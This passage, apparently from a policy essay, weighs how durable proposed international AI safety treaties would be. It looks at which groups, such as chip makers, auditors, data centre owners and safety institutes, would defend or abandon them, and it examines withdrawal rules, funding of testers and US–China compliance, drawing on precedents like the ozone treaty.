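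*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead. A developer could exceed a computing threshold if AI safety institutes judged its model's risks acceptable. Otherwise, governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would set and revise the threshold, and accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management.

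Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives to join, but their recommended provisions include neither. The provisions also do not cover withdrawal or how long the treaty would last. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Omitting an exit clause would therefore make the treaty legally harder to leave, but would not give any domestic group a reason to defend it.

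### Who would lose if the agreements ended?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, data centre owners would lose their chips if their country withdrew, so they would have a strong reason to oppose withdrawal. They would have much less reason to oppose the collapse of the whole agreement, because they could then rent out computing for large training runs again. The threat of losing chips would therefore work best on smaller members. If the United States left, the agreement would probably collapse, and nobody would be able to collect American chips.

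Chip makers would have mixed interests. The draft approves chip sales between members by default, so Nvidia could gain Chinese customers if the United States dropped its export controls. But the ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, and the council could cap annual chip production.

Each member would also have to create or empower an agency to enforce the research restrictions. Its officials would lose authority, and perhaps their jobs, if the agreement ended. But many AI researchers would gain if it ended. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, many of whom would have to change fields under the agreement. As a precedent, they cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, but their draft does not require members to offer researchers new jobs. They also suggest that governments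 could pay chip owners to hand over their chips. Once made, that payment would give the owners no reason to defend the agreement.

The conditional treaty would create a smaller but more committed group. Private auditors would lose income if it ended, and the institutes would lose the power to trigger a pause. But the American institute's loss of independence would make it a weak check on a president who wanted to leave. If the institutes set the threshold, they would also have a reason to keep it low, since a lower threshold would bring them more models to test.

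### Keeping the purpose fixed and the details open

Negotiators can reduce the conflict between durability and flexibility by making the agreement's purpose and inspections hard to drop while letting members change its limits and tests. This design requires defenders who gain from safe AI development in general, not from a particular limit or test.

| Design choice | Who might defend the agreement | Evidence from real treaties | Status for AI |
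|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable schedules | Companies that sell safer products | Strong for the ozone treaty | In both draft treaties, as adjustable limits |
| Scheduled scientific review | Scientists and officials who take part | Mixed | Every three years in Scher and colleagues' draft |
| Fees that fund testers whatever the test is | Testing organisations | None from the treaties examined | Only proposed |
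| Trade advantages for members | Exporters and their suppliers | Good for the ozone and chemical weapons treaties | In Scher and colleagues' draft, for chips |

Adjustable schedules may work less well for AI than they did for ozone. The ozone treaty's members mostly tightened its schedule, so a company that invested in substitute chemicals could expect demand to grow. AI limits may need to become stricter as training gets more efficient and looser as safety research advances. A company that invested to meet a strict limit could lose money when members relaxed it. Frequent changes would add to this risk. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise computing thresholds every couple of months.

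Reviews are useful only if they can change the rules. The ozone treaty's scientific reviews led to faster cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty review it every five years but have never amended it, and reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have mainly added non-binding measures. A fixed review date also gives opponents a deadline to organise around.

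Fees for testers are the least proven of these options. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from a test that the agreement names. It would have a reason to fight a switch to a better test, because it would lose that income. If a central fund instead paid the company the same amount to run whichever test scientists recommended, it would lose the money only if testing stopped or another company won the contract. It might still oppose a decision to test fewer models. The Indian experiment with pollution auditors did not examine whether central payment leads testers to defend the law.

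Scher and colleagues propose funding their technical body through contributions from the governments on the council. A later government could withhold its contribution, as the United States has done with the ozone treaty's fund. A levy on large data centres could fund the body without a new vote in Congress every year, but the data centres' owners would have a reason to lobby against it.

Trade advantages have the best record of attracting companies' support. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a 2022 review that found treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had ways to enforce their rules. Chips are a promising basis for such advantages because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed for the most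 precise step. If Taiwan and the Netherlands kept to the rules after a US withdrawal, American chip designers would lose their main manufacturer. But both rely on the United States for their security, so they might be unwilling to enforce the rules against it.

### One party with elections and one without

Elections make American commitments less stable, but they also make changes easier for other countries to predict. Chinese officials know when a new president could take office, and they can follow the lobbying and lawsuits over an American rule. However, they should not expect American voters to enforce a commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

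China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but their aims can also change, and outsiders would have less warning. Helfer reviews two studies of human rights treaties that suggest how this difference might affect compliance. The treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency if they notify the other members. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to do this, and they usually explained which rights they had suspended and for how long. Governments that faced little domestic accountability had less need for legal permission. One study also found that autocracies, unlike democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies.

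If AI agreements follow the same pattern, strict exit rules would restrain the United States more than China. The United States might leave openly and face lawsuits at home, while China could stay in and break the rules secretly. The comparison is imperfect because an AI limit restricts a government's power against its rivals rather than against its own citizens. The United States can also weaken an agreement without leaving it. Even so, American negotiators could reasonably object to strengthening the agreement's defenders at home if they saw no equivalent groups in China.

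Some safeguards depend less on domestic politics. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its promise. They note that this has little precedent and that even a very large sum might not outweigh the advantage of having far more powerful AI than anyone else. Scher and colleagues also mention letting each side permanently shut down the other's chips. That would make leaving very damaging, but it would also give each government a weapon against the other's economy.

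Inspections are less drastic. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10²² operations, a hundredth of the level at which the ban begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to enforce an agreement. That may be true of the leaders who sign it, but their successors might not share their concern. Outsiders can follow little of the debate inside China's government, so American officials would have to judge its commitment mainly by what their inspectors found.
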